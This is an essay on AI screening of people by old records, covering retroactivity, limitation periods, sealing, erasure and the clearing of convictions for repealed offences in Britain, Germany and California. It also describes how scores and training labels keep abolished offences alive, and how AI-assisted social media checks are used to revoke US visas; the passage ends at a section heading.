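# Should AI systems judge people on old data that norms have since outgrown?

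## The question, and four legal limits on judging the past

Courts, employers, lenders, landlords and border officials have long judged people partly on records, many of which date from a time with different laws and customs. AI systems now do much of the reading, searching archives, matching names across them and turning the results into scores that may not show how old the underlying entries are. Long before computers, lawyers argued over how much an old entry should count and whether to judge it by the standards of its own time or ours. The law now has four limits on judging people by their past: a ban on retroactive punishment, limitation periods, the sealing of records and, much more recently, a right to have personal data erased.

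An invented case shows why one rule is not enough. Martin was born in England in 1956. In 1980, as a young teacher in a state school, he caned a boy for fighting and recorded it in the punishment book, as the school required. In 1984 a court convicted him of having consensual sex with a man of twenty, because the age of consent between men was then twenty-one. He lost his job. In 1986 magistrates fined him for shoplifting. He is now seventy, has had no trouble with the law since, and wants to rent a flat from an agent who screens every applicant with software.

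The 1984 conviction rests on a norm that has since softened. England lowered the age of consent between men to eighteen in 1994 and to sixteen in 2001, so Martin was a criminal under the norm of the time (the law or accepted standard in force when he acted) but not under the later norm (the one in force when someone judges him). The norm on caning has become stricter. English state schools lost the power to cane in 1987, and a teacher who did today what Martin did in 1980 could expect a charge of assault. Theft was a crime in 1986 and still is, but Martin has changed from a man of thirty who had lost his career to a pensioner. Society can change too. If people steal less than they did, or the police record theft differently, an entry from 1986 no longer carries the same information about the risk of another theft.

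If we judge people by the standards of their own day, we excuse Martin for the caning but still hold his 1984 conviction against him. If we use today's standards, we do the reverse. Neither approach settles the shoplifting, where the only question is how long an accurate record of a real crime should count.

While the records stayed on paper, they would not have kept him from getting the flat. The punishment book sat in a county record office and the court reports on microfilm in a library, and no letting agent would have paid somebody to spend a week looking for them. Lawyers call this practical obscurity, meaning that a record is open to everyone in theory but almost nobody sees it. Inexpensive search ends that obscurity, and software also links sources that nobody used to read together. It treats the "M." in the punishment book, the defendant in the newspaper and the applicant for the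 flat as one person, wrongly if the matching is poor. Much of this is ordinary automation, consisting of a database query and a rule for comparing names.

Machine learning adds inferences, which are conclusions drawn from recorded facts, such as a risk score. A system can turn three entries, each with its date and explanation, into a number for "tenancy risk" or a phrase like "history of violence and dishonesty", with the dates left out. It also operates at a larger scale. A clerk prejudiced against old convictions harms only the applicants that clerk handles, while a screening product that thousands of agents buy gives Martin the same answer wherever he applies.

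The agent would deny punishing Martin for anything, with some justification. Punishment is based on what a person deserves for a past act, whereas a screening score uses the act as evidence of what the person will probably do. Most legal limits on judging people by their past developed around punishment, and a large part of the difficulty with AI is deciding how far those limits apply to prediction.

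### The ban on retroactive punishment

Non-retroactivity is the principle that no one is punished under a rule made after the act. It appears in Article 11 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, reprinted in San Francisco State University's *Principal Human Rights Treaties and Conventions*, and two binding treaties use nearly the same words. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2024), Article 7 forbids holding anyone guilty for conduct that "did not constitute a criminal offence under national or international law" when it took place, and forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied then. Governments may not suspend the article even in wartime.

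Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights contains both prohibitions and adds that if the law later provides for a lighter penalty, "the offender shall benefit thereby" (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Prohibition on retrospective criminal laws*, 2013). The European text has no such sentence, but European judges have since read this principle, known as *lex mitior* or the more lenient later law, into Article 7. Together, the two principles give an accused person the more lenient norm, whether the law has since become harsher or milder. Both treaties make an exception for acts that were already criminal under the general principles of law that nations recognise, so a state cannot shield atrocities from later prosecution by legalising them at the time.

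American law's definition of an *ex post facto* law, a law made after the fact, comes from *Calder v. Bull*, a 1798 U.S. Supreme Court case about a will. The Connecticut legislature had ordered a new hearing in the probate case, and the family that lost the inheritance argued that the order was an *ex post facto* law, which the Constitution forbids. Justice Samuel Chase answered that the ban protects people from punishment, while other clauses protect their property. He said the ban covers four kinds of law: those that make a crime of an act that was innocent when done, make a crime more serious than it was when committed, increase the penalty, or loosen the rules of evidence in order to convict. A law that "mollifies the rigor of the criminal law" may apply to past acts, however old.

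The fourth kind comes closest to what AI does to an archive, but it doesn't quite fit. Chase meant statutes that let a court convict on one witness where the old law required two. A program that finds a forgotten punishment book in seconds makes more evidence available without changing the rule.

Two reasons support the ban. One is fair warning, since a person cannot avoid breaking a rule that does not yet exist. Justice Clarence Thomas restated this reason in his concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ellingburg v. United States* (2026), drawing on the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone. Blackstone thought such laws were worse than the emperor Caligula's practice of posting laws in tiny letters on high pillars, since Romans could at least have found a way to read those.

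The other reason for the ban is the danger of arbitrary power. Chase traced the ban to Acts of Parliament that singled out particular people for death or banishment, and he blamed most of these Acts on "ambition, or personal resentment and vindictive malice". A legislature that writes rules for the past knows whom they will catch, which it would not know if it were writing rules for the future. A company that sets its screening criteria today, when the archive is already searchable, is in much the same position, though no constitution treats it as a legislature.

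### Where punishment stops

The outcome then depends on what counts as punishment, and courts have defined it in a way that excludes most prediction. The plainest American statement is in the Supreme Court's *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997). Leroy Hendricks, whose sexual offences against children went back to 1955, was close to release from prison when Kansas used a new statute to confine him in an institution as a "sexually violent predator". Hendricks argued that this was new punishment for old crimes. The Court disagreed. It said the statute did not assign blame for the earlier conduct but used it "solely for evidentiary purposes", to show a mental abnormality or to support a finding of future danger.

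That reasoning would excuse almost any risk score, but the Kansas scheme had safeguards that most scores lack. The state had to prove to a jury, beyond reasonable doubt, that a person was dangerous and had a present mental condition that made the danger hard to control. An order lasted a year at most, after which the state had to prove its case again to the same standard. The confinement stood even though a defence psychiatrist testified that nobody could predict a sex offender's future dangerousness with any accuracy.

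Six years later the U.S. Supreme Court (2003), in *Smith v. Doe*, let Alaska place people on its register of sex offenders for crimes that predated the register, again because the measure was not punitive. The Court accepted that Alaska could treat a conviction as evidence of a substantial risk of reoffending. Ellman (2015), in *Frightening and High*, disputes the statistics behind that belief. The objection matters because a measure allowed as prediction rather than punishment has little left to justify it if the prediction is wrong.

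The line between civil measures and punishment can shift. *Sex Offender Regulations* (Porte, 2018) cites a 2016 federal appeals court ruling that a later set of registry rules did violate the ban. In January 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a restitution order of $7,567.25, made under a statute passed after the crime, was punishment. The Court's test starts with the statute's text and structure. Congress had called restitution a penalty, put it in the criminal code and had judges impose it at sentencing. Where text and structure indicate a civil measure, the challenger needs "the clearest proof" that the scheme is punitive anyway. Justice Thomas, who had written the *Hendricks* opinion, argued for a broader ban. He said that in 1798 "punishment" for a "crime" meant any coercive penalty for a public wrong, so the ban should cover many laws that legislatures label civil. Only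 one other justice joined him.

The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a measure is a penalty under Article 7 by considering its nature, aim and severity, whatever it is called. Under its case law, many measures are not penalties, including entry on a sex-offender register, DNA profiling of convicted people, loss of a licence to practise as a liquidator, disqualification from elected office, job restrictions on former KGB agents and expulsion from the country (immigration law can be applied to past conduct with few constraints). These measures resemble decisions for which people now use screening software. A private landlord's refusal to let a flat is even further from being a penalty, because Article 7 applies only where someone has been found guilty of an offence.

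So non-retroactivity, the one device designed for a change of norms, gives Martin little legal help. But part of its reasoning also applies to prediction, because what an act is evidence of depends on the norm of the time. If teachers all over the country caned boys in 1980 and the rules allowed it, the entry in the punishment book is hardly any evidence of whether Martin is more violent than other men his age. The same act in 2020, when it was illegal and contrary to teachers' training, would be much stronger evidence. A system that interprets the old entry by the later norm therefore makes a factual error, whether or not it is also unfair.

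### Limitation periods

A limitation period is the fixed time within which a claimant must bring a claim or a prosecutor must bring a charge. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Clock Start Ticking* (2020) gives the usual reasons for having one. Memories fade, documents decay and witnesses die, so a late trial is more likely to go wrong. A deadline also pushes people to sue while the evidence is fresh. And it gives potential defendants what lawyers call repose, which means that once the deadline passes they can stop worrying about a case and stop keeping old papers for it.

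Digital archives only partly weaken the argument that evidence decays. A scanned page from 1980 is still legible, but the headmaster who could have explained it is dead. The accused person may be worse off when the record survives without its context than if both had been lost. Better storage doesn't weaken the case for repose, and if anything makes repose more valuable.

Statutes of limitations can also bar people with good claims. In *Rotkiske v. Klemm*, which the Congressional Research Service uses as its example, a debt collector won a default judgment in 2009 against a man who, by his own account, never heard of the lawsuit because the papers had gone to the wrong person. He found out in 2014 and sued in 2015. The statute gave him one year from the violation, so his time had run out years before he knew he had a claim. Legislatures can soften this with a discovery rule, which starts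 the clock when the injured person learns of the harm or should have, but leaves defendants without a firm end date. They can also be stricter and pass a statute of repose, which runs from the defendant's last act and can expire before anyone is hurt, as with the eighteen-year limit on many claims against makers of small aircraft.

Once the time limit for prosecuting a crime has expired, the state generally cannot revive it. California passed a law in 1993 to reopen old child abuse cases, and in 1998 it charged Marion Stogner with acts from between 1955 and 1973, for which the original limit had been three years. In *Stogner v. California* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that reviving the expired limit violated the ban on *ex post facto* laws. The majority treated a limitation period as a judgment that after a certain time no amount of evidence is enough to convict.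 States may still extend a limit that has not expired, and the European Court of Human Rights makes the same distinction. War crimes and crimes against humanity are an exception and may never become time-barred.

Civil claims have no such protection. New York revived expired suits over child abuse, as the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 70* notes. It is easy to see why voters wanted this, because many victims cannot speak of the abuse until long after an ordinary deadline. An expired deadline also does not always stop the state from acting on an offence. In a 2018 case from Italy, the national courts had dropped a prosecution for illegal building because time had run out, but had recorded that every element of the offence was present. The state confiscated the land anyway, and the European Court of Human Rights found no breach of Article 7 in that defendant's case. The deadline had ended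 the prosecution but left the finding in place, and screening systems collect such findings.

### Sealing and spent convictions

The remaining limits act on the record itself. Sealing keeps a record but closes it to most users. Expungement removes the record or has the law treat it as if it did not exist. The meanings of both terms vary from place to place. In Britain, a conviction can become "spent" after a set time, which means the person need not disclose it for most purposes. The Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 then treats the person as if the offence had never happened, with exceptions for sensitive work such as jobs with children.

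Rehabilitation is the reason for all of these. A sentence is supposed to end, but a conviction that every employer and landlord can see for life extends the punishment beyond what the judge imposed. Someone who can get a job and a home also has more to lose by offending again, so the public benefits when old convictions stop keeping people out of work and housing. However, the conviction is true, and an employer who hires without knowing about it may be harmed if things go badly. Most schemes compromise by setting waiting periods that grow with the sentence and excluding the gravest crimes altogether.

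Chase, the U.S. Supreme Court justice, knew an older version of the idea. He thought "statutes of oblivion or of pardon" were among the retrospective laws that could be just. An eighteenth-century legislature could not make other people's copies of a record disappear, and a modern one cannot easily do so either. Martin's shoplifting fine became spent decades ago, but the local newspaper's report of it did not change.

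### Erasure

A right to erasure addresses those other copies. Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) lets a person require a "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, to delete data about that person without undue delay. The right is based on the ideas that an organisation which collects data for a purpose has no continuing claim to them once that purpose is gone, and that people should keep some control over the data others hold about them.

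The right needs a ground, and the article gives six:

- the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it had;
- the person withdraws consent, and no other legal basis remains;
- the person objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue (against direct marketing, the objection is enough by itself);
- the controller processed the data unlawfully;
- another law requires deletion;
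- an online service collected the data from a child.

A controller that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others processing it that the person wants links and copies removed. In the 2014 *Google Spain* case, before the regulation, the EU's highest court had already allowed people to have some search results about them removed.

The right to erasure has broad exceptions. It does not apply where processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, a legal duty or official task, public health, or legal claims. It also does not apply to archiving in the public interest, research or statistics if erasure would prevent or seriously impair that work.

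Britain kept a near-identical article when it left the EU, so Martin can invoke it. His strongest case is against the screening company, which has to show that it still needs a fine from 1986 to judge a tenant in 2026. But he must first find out that the company exists and holds the entry. His case is weaker against the court, whose file serves an official task, the newspaper, which can plead freedom of expression, and the record office, which is an archive. None of the six grounds mentions the age of the data or a change in the law. The softened norm could help him only indirectly, by supporting an argument that nobody can need a record of a conviction for something that is no longer a crime.

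### The four devices compared

| Device | What it stops | Who must invoke it | Change of norms, or passage of time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-retroactivity | The charge, or a heavier penalty, under a later rule | The accused, in court | Change of norms; the more lenient later law covers softening |
| Limitation period | The charge or claim | Usually the defendant; in some systems the court applies it unasked | Passage of time |
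| Sealing and spent convictions | Access and, for spent convictions, most uses | The person by application, or nobody where the law makes it automatic | Mostly passage of time; some schemes cover repealed offences |
| Right to erasure | Storage | Usually the person, by a request to each controller | Neither directly; time counts once the purpose has lapsed |

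## Convictions for acts that are no longer crimes

Martin's 1984 conviction is the simplest kind of outdated record. The law he broke no longer exists, and few people in Britain would now defend it. But the conviction stays on his record until he asks the government to remove it. Other countries that have repealed similar laws also leave much of the work of clearing a record to the person convicted.

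### Disregards and pardons in Britain

Since October 2012, men convicted of consensual gay sex have been able to apply to the Home Office, the British interior ministry, for a "disregard". The Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 at first covered only buggery, gross indecency and the equivalent military offences. The other person must have consented and been at least sixteen, and the same conduct must be legal now, which excludes sex in a public lavatory. Martin meets all these conditions.

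The law treats a man whose application succeeds as never having committed the offence. The police delete the entry from their electronic names database. For paper police files, and for court and other listed official records, an order from the Home Office (2012) defines "delete" as leaving the entry in place and adding a note that the conviction is disregarded. Newspapers and commercial databases don't have to do either, because the Act covers only records that public bodies keep.

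Parliament added pardons in 2017. Men who had already died received one automatically, but a living man gets one only if he first obtains a disregard. The legal charity Public Law Project objected in *PLP raises concerns on disregard scheme for historic consensual gay sex offences* that the scheme was hard to use. It had found that only 320 applications had been made by June 2016, of which 83 had succeeded.

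The Home Office's *Disregard process for convictions for decriminalised sexual offences (consensual gay sex)* (2022) reports that only 522 people applied in the scheme's first ten years, to have 785 convictions disregarded. Officials found 208 eligible and refused 568. Of the refusals, 402 were for offences outside the scope of the Act, 103 concerned public lavatories, and 33 were for convictions of which no record could be found.

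In June 2023 the government opened the scheme to women and to any repealed offence that the authorities had used against same-sex activity, but this didn't bring in many of the people whose offences had been out of scope. The Home Office's *Historical same-sex sexual conviction disregards and pardons, June 2023 to March 2025* (2025) records 36 applicants in the first nine and a half months. Its *Historical same-sex sexual conviction disregards and pardons, April 2025 to March 2026* (2026) records 36 more in the following year and 22 in the year after that. Officials disregarded 76 convictions from those three periods, of which 70 were military and only two fell outside the categories that the original scheme had covered.

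Fewer than 300 convictions have been disregarded since 2012. A common estimate in 2016 was that 15,000 men with such convictions were still alive, so the scheme has reached perhaps 2% of them. In PinkNews' *UK Home Office failing to erase 71 percent of historical convictions* (2019), the campaigner Peter Tatchell suggested that many older men who had suffered at the hands of the state were wary of dealing with it again. The form requires a man to describe to officials the sex for which he was prosecuted.

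### Germany's law of 2017

In Germany, people do not have to apply to have the judgment itself set aside. With the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *StrRehaHomG* (2017), parliament quashed convictions handed down in West and East Germany after 8 May 1945 for consensual homosexual acts. The law excludes cases involving anyone under sixteen and acts that would still count as sexual abuse, for example of a prisoner or a patient.

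Convicted people must still apply for any practical benefit. A prosecutor will issue a certificate of rehabilitation, and may accept the person's sworn statement as evidence if the court file has been lost or destroyed. The person can then ask to have the entry removed from the federal register of convictions. Compensation requires a claim to another office and is €3,000 for each judgment, plus €1,500 for each year or part of a year in custody.

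Courts issued an estimated 69,000 judgments under these provisions between 1945 and 1994. The Bundesamt für Justiz's *Verlängerung der Antragsfrist im StrRehaHomG* (2022) reports that by mid-July 2022, 335 people had claimed compensation and 259 had received it. Some of them had never been convicted, since a supplementary scheme also pays people whom the state only investigated. The government extended the deadline by five years, to July 2027. Many of those convicted had died before 2017, so 335 out of 69,000 understates the share of eligible people who came forward, but it is still a very small number for a scheme that offers money.

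### Clearing cannabis records

Cannabis allows a better comparison, because California tried both methods on the same convictions. When its voters legalised the drug in November 2016, they also let people petition a court to reduce or dismiss old convictions. In San Francisco, 23 people had done so by early 2018. The district attorney then decided to clear the records without waiting for petitions, and Code for America, a non-profit, wrote software to find the eligible cases in the county's data. In February 2019 the office announced that it had identified more than 9,300 cases. The software used ordinary automation to compare offence codes and dates against the new law.

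A 2018 state law extended the idea to all of California. It required the state justice department to search its files for eligible convictions, which officials estimated at about 220,000, and gave prosecutors until July 2020 to object. Some courts were still slow to update their records, so the legislature set new deadlines in 2022.

When Germany legalised possession of up to 25 grams of cannabis for adults on 1 April 2024, sentences that people had not yet served for acts that were now legal lapsed automatically. Khourdaji, an industry analyst, cites a survey of the German states by the broadcaster ARD which found that more than 125 prisoners had gone free. Under the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Cannabisgesetz* (2024), however, a conviction is deleted from the record only if the convicted person asks a prosecutor to confirm that the entry qualifies, which was not possible until January 2025. If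 the same judgment also covers something that is still a crime, the whole entry stays.

Prosecutors in Rhineland-Palatinate reported few applications at first but expected many more, according to a document of the state parliament, the Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz. They also expected the checks to be laborious, because they have to request the case file for each application, and the archives have destroyed some of those files under their retention rules.

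The main argument for requiring applications is that the register often lacks the facts that determine eligibility. An entry for cannabis possession may not give the weight, and an entry for gross indecency may not show whether the other man consented or how old he was. A state that clears every conviction under a given heading will therefore sometimes clear one for abuse. In the first ten years of the British scheme, though, officials refused only 29 of the 785 convictions because the other person had not consented or was under sixteen. People with such convictions may be less likely to apply, so the true share could be higher. But a government could clear the convictions that its own files show to be eligible and ask for evidence only in doubtful cases. Requiring everyone to apply leaves nearly all the eligible records in place, where software can find them.

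### What the law says when a rule softens

The principle of the more lenient later law seems like it should help here. The leading European case is *Scoppola v. Italy (No. 2)*, decided by the European Court of Human Rights in 2009. Franco Scoppola killed his wife in 1999. Soon afterwards, Italy changed its law so that defendants who accepted a quick trial based on the case file would get thirty years instead of life. Scoppola accepted, and a judge sentenced him to thirty years in November 2000. On the same day, a new decree restored life imprisonment for cases like his, and an appeal court applied it. The European Court found a breach of Article 7 by eleven votes to six, holding that the article implicitly requires courts to apply a more lenient law passed after the offence but before the final judgment.

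American law takes the opposite position by default. Under the old common law, a repeal ended every prosecution still open under the repealed statute, including cases on appeal. Congress reversed this in 1871 with a saving statute, which provides that a repeal does not "release or extinguish any penalty" already incurred unless the new law expressly says so. Many states have similar statutes. A defendant can therefore go to prison for an act that became legal before the trial. Courts sometimes find that Congress meant otherwise. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court applied lighter crack cocaine penalties to people who had offended before the change but were sentenced after it.

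Both rules determine which penalty a court imposes in a case that is still open. Martin's case closed in 1984, so neither rule applies to it. A letting agent who counts the conviction against him is not applying the old law or the new one.

*Strafschärfende Berücksichtigung von Vorahndungen, die den unerlaubten Besitz von Marihuana betreffen* (2024), a decision by the Bavarian court BayObLG, concerned a man who had sworn at a police officer at Nuremberg station and resisted arrest. He got four months in prison, partly because he already had two suspended sentences for possessing 9.65 and 9.9 grams of marijuana. By the time of his final appeal, possessing either amount was legal, and the two suspended sentences had lapsed automatically. The court still upheld the four months in June 2024, reasoning that a judge who takes account of an earlier conviction relies only on the fact that it exists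 and does not apply the law behind it.

The court did accept that the more lenient law governs which old convictions a judge may use. German judges may not hold a conviction against a defendant once it has been removed from the register or is due for removal. But the provisions for removing cannabis entries would not take effect for another six months, and removal would then require an application. The man's sentence therefore depended on when the removal procedure began, although the legislature had already decided that his conduct should be legal.

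The U.S. Supreme Court reached a similar result a month earlier in *Brown v. United States*, which concerned a law that sets a long minimum sentence for people caught with a gun after three serious convictions. The Court held that a state drug conviction counts if the drug was on the federal list at the time of that offence, even if the government has since removed it.

### How an abolished offence stays in a score

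If trained judges may count such convictions, a private company's software is unlikely to leave them out by default. Suppose Martin's letting agent uses a simple points score and refuses anyone with six points or more. The rules and points are invented.

| Rule | With the 1984 conviction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| One conviction: 2 points; two or more: 4 points | 4 | 2 |
| First conviction before the age of thirty: 2 points | 2 | 0 |
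| New conviction within three years of an earlier one: 2 points | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 2 |

Removing the abolished offence lowers Martin's score by six points, although a second conviction adds only two under the first rule. The other four come from how the offence affects the scoring of his shoplifting fine. With the 1984 conviction on file, he is treated as a repeat offender who started in his twenties rather than as someone who stole once, at thirty. If the company deletes the conviction but keeps "age at first conviction: 28" as a separate field, he still scores four.

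Real risk assessment tools use counts of this kind. Many American courts consult the Public Safety Assessment, a points table, when deciding whether to release someone before trial. It adds a point for an earlier misdemeanour conviction, whatever the misdemeanour was.

Acts that are no longer crimes can also reach an AI system through arrest records. Most record-clearing laws deal with convictions, so someone who was arrested but never charged may have nothing that qualifies. In Germany, a successful cannabis application obliges the federal register to delete its entry, but the police keep their own case systems, which can list a person on suspicion alone. A program that counts "contacts with the police" can still pick up the same incident from those systems.

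Private copies are even harder to clear. A company that bought or scraped court lists before a state cleared its records can keep selling the old version unless the law requires it to check for changes. Background-check firms have done this with many kinds of sealed records. Once the official record is gone, the company's copy may be the only one left, with nothing official to contradict it.

These three problems can arise in any database, but the fourth is particular to machine learning. Developers train a model on past cases, each labelled with what happened next, such as "arrested again within two years". If the police made many of those arrests for cannabis, the model learns to predict cannabis arrests as well as others. If 300 out of 1,000 people in the training data were arrested again, 120 of them only for possessing cannabis, its average risk estimate will be 30 per cent. Once possession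 is legal, only 18 per cent of the same people, behaving in the same way, would be arrested again.

German data show how much such labels can change when the law does. An interim evaluation of the cannabis law, summarised in osna.fm's *Usage & Crime Trends*, found about 100,000 fewer criminal proceedings in 2024 than in 2023, while the number of users stayed roughly the same. Berlin police recorded 8,431 cannabis offences in the twelve months before the law changed, of which 6,972 were in the general category, which excludes dealing, importing and large quantities. They recorded 1,685 offences in the first seven months under the new law. The city government warned Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, that the two periods are hard to compare because the recording categories changed too. If a developer joins the two series without adjustment, a model trained on them will treat the drop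 in recorded offences from April 2024 as a change in Berliners' behaviour.

Clearing one person's record does not change what the model has already learned about which ages, addresses and work histories went with a cannabis arrest. The model will apply that pattern to people who have never been arrested for cannabis.

### Whether breaking a repealed law is still evidence

A serious argument for counting these convictions anyway is that the person knowingly broke a law that was in force at the time. Someone who breaks laws they disagree with may break others, or may ignore the terms of a lease. The Bavarian court relied on a version of this argument. Two courts had warned the man and given him suspended sentences, and he offended again while both sentences were still running. The judges said the later change in the law did not undo the warnings.

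The argument has some force on those facts. The warnings were personal and recent, and the new offence came less than a year after the second. But his disregard of a warning is what counts against him, and a program given only "two previous convictions" has no record of the warnings. The argument also doesn't apply to Martin, whose conviction is forty-two years old and who has had no trouble with the law since 1986.

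It also assumes that a conviction separates people who break laws from people who keep them, but when a law is widely ignored, a conviction mostly shows whom the police caught. The German evaluation estimated that 5.3 million adults used cannabis in 2024. Even if each of the 100,000 proceedings that disappeared had concerned a different person, they would have involved about one user in fifty per year. Most people who broke the old law had clean records, so a landlord who prefers applicants without a cannabis conviction still accepts many cannabis users and learns little about who respects rules.

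How much a breach reveals also depends on how hard the law was to obey. Giving up cannabis is a modest inconvenience for most people, but the law of 1984 required Martin to give up a relationship that a heterosexual man could have had legally. His willingness to break that law is poor evidence about whether he would break one against theft or property damage. Legislatures have recognised a similar difference. Germany quashed the convictions for homosexual acts, and its justice minister called the prosecutions a gross injustice by today's standards, whereas its cannabis law left the guilty verdicts standing and only allowed people to have the entries removed. The Bavarian judges cited that choice in support of their decision. A repeal that only changes policy leaves more room for the argument than one that condemns the old law.

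One could test the argument by matching people whose only conviction is for an abolished offence with similar people who have no record, then comparing how often each group later commits acts that are still crimes. Even if the first group had a higher rate, the conviction itself might have caused the difference. Martin lost his job because of his 1984 conviction, and two years later he stole from a shop. A model trained on lives like his would associate gross indecency with theft, and its predictions might be quite accurate without reflecting anything about his character.

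## Old social media posts screened for visas and jobs

The law under which Martin was convicted in 1984 later became more lenient, but the official standard for foreigners in the United States who posted about the war in Gaza became stricter, in little more than a year. In *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law*, the federal judge William Young (2025) quotes a 2021 memorandum in which the Secretary of Homeland Security told immigration officers that a noncitizen's use of free speech rights "should never be a factor" in enforcement. A Texas court struck the memorandum down in 2022, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2023, four months before the war began. In January 2025 President Trump signed two executive orders, one directed partly at foreigners with "hostile attitudes" toward American culture, government or institutions, and the other at antisemitism. By March, officials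 were revoking visas over things people had said while the old memorandum applied.

### From a name on a list to a revoked visa

"Catch and Revoke" is the State Department's name for its effort to find visa holders with views it considers hostile and cancel their visas. The news site Axios reported on 6 March 2025 that, according to senior officials, the programme was using AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. A month later NBC News reported that a Homeland Security task force was using data tools to search the social media histories of about 1.5 million foreign students. Much of what the public knows about the programme's use of AI comes from these two reports. Secretary of State Marco Rubio has declined to explain how the government identifies people, "because obviously we're looking for more people".

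The process depended heavily on human analysts, according to officials who testified in July 2025 at the trial of a lawsuit brought by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of the immigration enforcement agency ICE, set up a "Tiger Team" to review about 5,000 names. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Memorandum of Decision* (2026), which relies on the findings from that trial, records that most of the names came from Canary Mission. This anonymous website profiles people it accuses of promoting hatred of the United States, Israel and Jews. A private group had therefore searched the archive and chosen whom to include before any official looked at it.

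The team wrote reports on fewer than 5% of the 5,000. Each report went to ICE's National Security Division, which could send a referral letter to the State Department. John Armstrong, the senior official in its consular bureau, could approve revoking a visa. For green card holders, and for anyone the government wanted to deport on foreign policy grounds, he made a recommendation to Rubio, who had to decide personally. The State Department then told Homeland Security, whose agents could arrest the person. Peter Hatch, who ran the ICE intelligence office, testified that he could not recall anyone referring a student protester for visa revocation before 2025, according to First Amendment Watch.

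Armstrong also agreed in his testimony that someone could lose a visa for criticising Zionism or Israel's actions in Gaza, calling Israel an apartheid state or calling for an arms embargo, Good Morning America reported. He could not remember any concrete guidance on what counted as antisemitism, and said there was a common understanding of it "in our culture". But the State Department had published a definition, which said that criticism of Israel similar to criticism of any other country was not antisemitic.

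Three labour unions, led by the car workers' union UAW, allege a wider programme in their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026). They say it also targets hostility to American culture, criticism of the Trump administration and comments making light of the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The State Department has confirmed that it targets such comments about Kirk's murder. In October 2025 it revoked six people's visas over them and posted examples online.

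The unions also list software that the two departments have licensed. The maker of one product, Fivecast ONYX, advertises that it can track changes in a person's "sentiment and emotion" and assign a level of risk. The maker of another, Babel X, offers searches that keep running after the first check. Having a licence doesn't mean an agency used the tool to pick out any particular student, and the unions allege only that the government uses "these or other similar" products. But in August 2025 the State Department said that all 55 million visa holders were subject to continuous vetting, and staff could hardly check that many people by reading alone. If a filter wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them, it would produce 55,000 false leads.

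### How far back the government looks

Under the new policy, a cable that Rubio sent to consulates on 25 March 2025 required social media checks for several groups. These included anyone applying for a student or exchange visa who had held one in the United States between 7 October 2023 and 31 August 2024, a period that covers the campus protests over Gaza. Such applicants therefore got extra scrutiny for having been in the country at that time, whether or not they had joined the protests.

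Government lawyers read the cable more narrowly. Clayton and Jude (2026), in *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, point out that a post "may be indicative of ineligibility" and give an officer reason to ask questions, but that consular officers may not revoke a visa on suspicion alone. However, the State Department's manual, which the unions quote, allows the department itself to revoke a visa when it suspects that the holder is ineligible.

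Since 2019, most US visa applicants have had to list the social media accounts they used in the previous five years. In 2021 the White House office that reviews government forms rejected a plan to put a similar question on immigration forms, because Homeland Security had not shown that the answers would be useful. In February 2026 the office approved a new version, which covers about 3.5 million people a year, including American citizens who sponsor relatives. For visitors from countries in the visa waiver programme, the question has been optional since it first appeared on their form in 2016. The border agency proposed making it compulsory in December 2025, but it stays optional until such a change takes effect.

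Deleting old posts may not help visa applicants. In May 2025 the State Department told officers vetting people bound for Harvard to consider whether private accounts or no online presence might be a sign of "evasiveness". In June it told all student and exchange applicants to make their profiles public, and in December it extended this to skilled workers on H-1B visas and their families.

The clearest documented penalty for older speech was for a newspaper article. In March 2024, Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, co-wrote an opinion piece in the student paper urging the university to divest from Israel and acknowledge what the piece called a genocide in Gaza. A year later the State Department revoked her visa and masked agents arrested her in the street. The Knight Institute's *Official Confirms State Department Considered Statements Critical of Israel and US*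 reports that Armstrong, a senior official, admitted that the memo recommending the revocation had highlighted the article. Another senior official had worried beforehand that there was no evidence of antisemitism or support for terrorism. An immigration judge later ended the deportation case against her.

The case of Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, is closer to one about social media. The ICE report on him concluded that he "appears to post pro-Palestinian content". Agents arrested him in mid-March 2025, within two weeks of the first news about the programme. He had therefore probably written much of that content before the policy existed, although the quoted conclusion gives no dates. There seems to be no confirmed case yet of someone losing a visa over a post from many years earlier, but the five-year account lists make one possible.

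### What the courts have decided

Judge Young ruled for the professors on 30 September 2025. He held that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same free speech rights as citizens, and that officials had deliberately tried to frighten them into silence. According to the Knight Institute's *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, he declared the deportation policy unconstitutional and set it aside in January 2026. He also ordered a quick procedure for the associations' members to challenge any change to their immigration status, but the appeals court has suspended that part. The government's appeal has no hearing date yet. Young did not issue the injunction the professors wanted, and the Knight Institute, which represents them, argues they need one because officials still deny that the policy exists.

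A California court went further in August 2026, in a case brought by Stanford's student newspaper and an anonymous student. It held that the provisions on visa revocation and foreign policy deportation violate the Constitution when the government uses them against protected speech.

The unions' case is at an earlier stage. The government asked the court to dismiss it without deciding whether the surveillance was lawful. It argued that the unions had offered only survey results and descriptions of anonymous members, none of whom faced an imminent and credible threat, and that challenges to deportation belong in the immigration courts. Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected both arguments on 1 October 2026. He found the unions entitled to sue, both for themselves and for their members, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile,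 Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. The two sides may now test the allegations about AI by exchanging evidence, which would matter a great deal because so little about the software is public.

A fourth case concerns old work rather than old posts. In July 2026 Judge James Boasberg blocked a policy that exposed foreign researchers to visa denial and deportation for studying disinformation and hate speech. He said researchers could reasonably fear for their status "simply because they work in content moderation" (Raymond 2026, *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers*). Many entered the field when Western governments were encouraging it.

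### Why the ban on retroactive punishment gives little help

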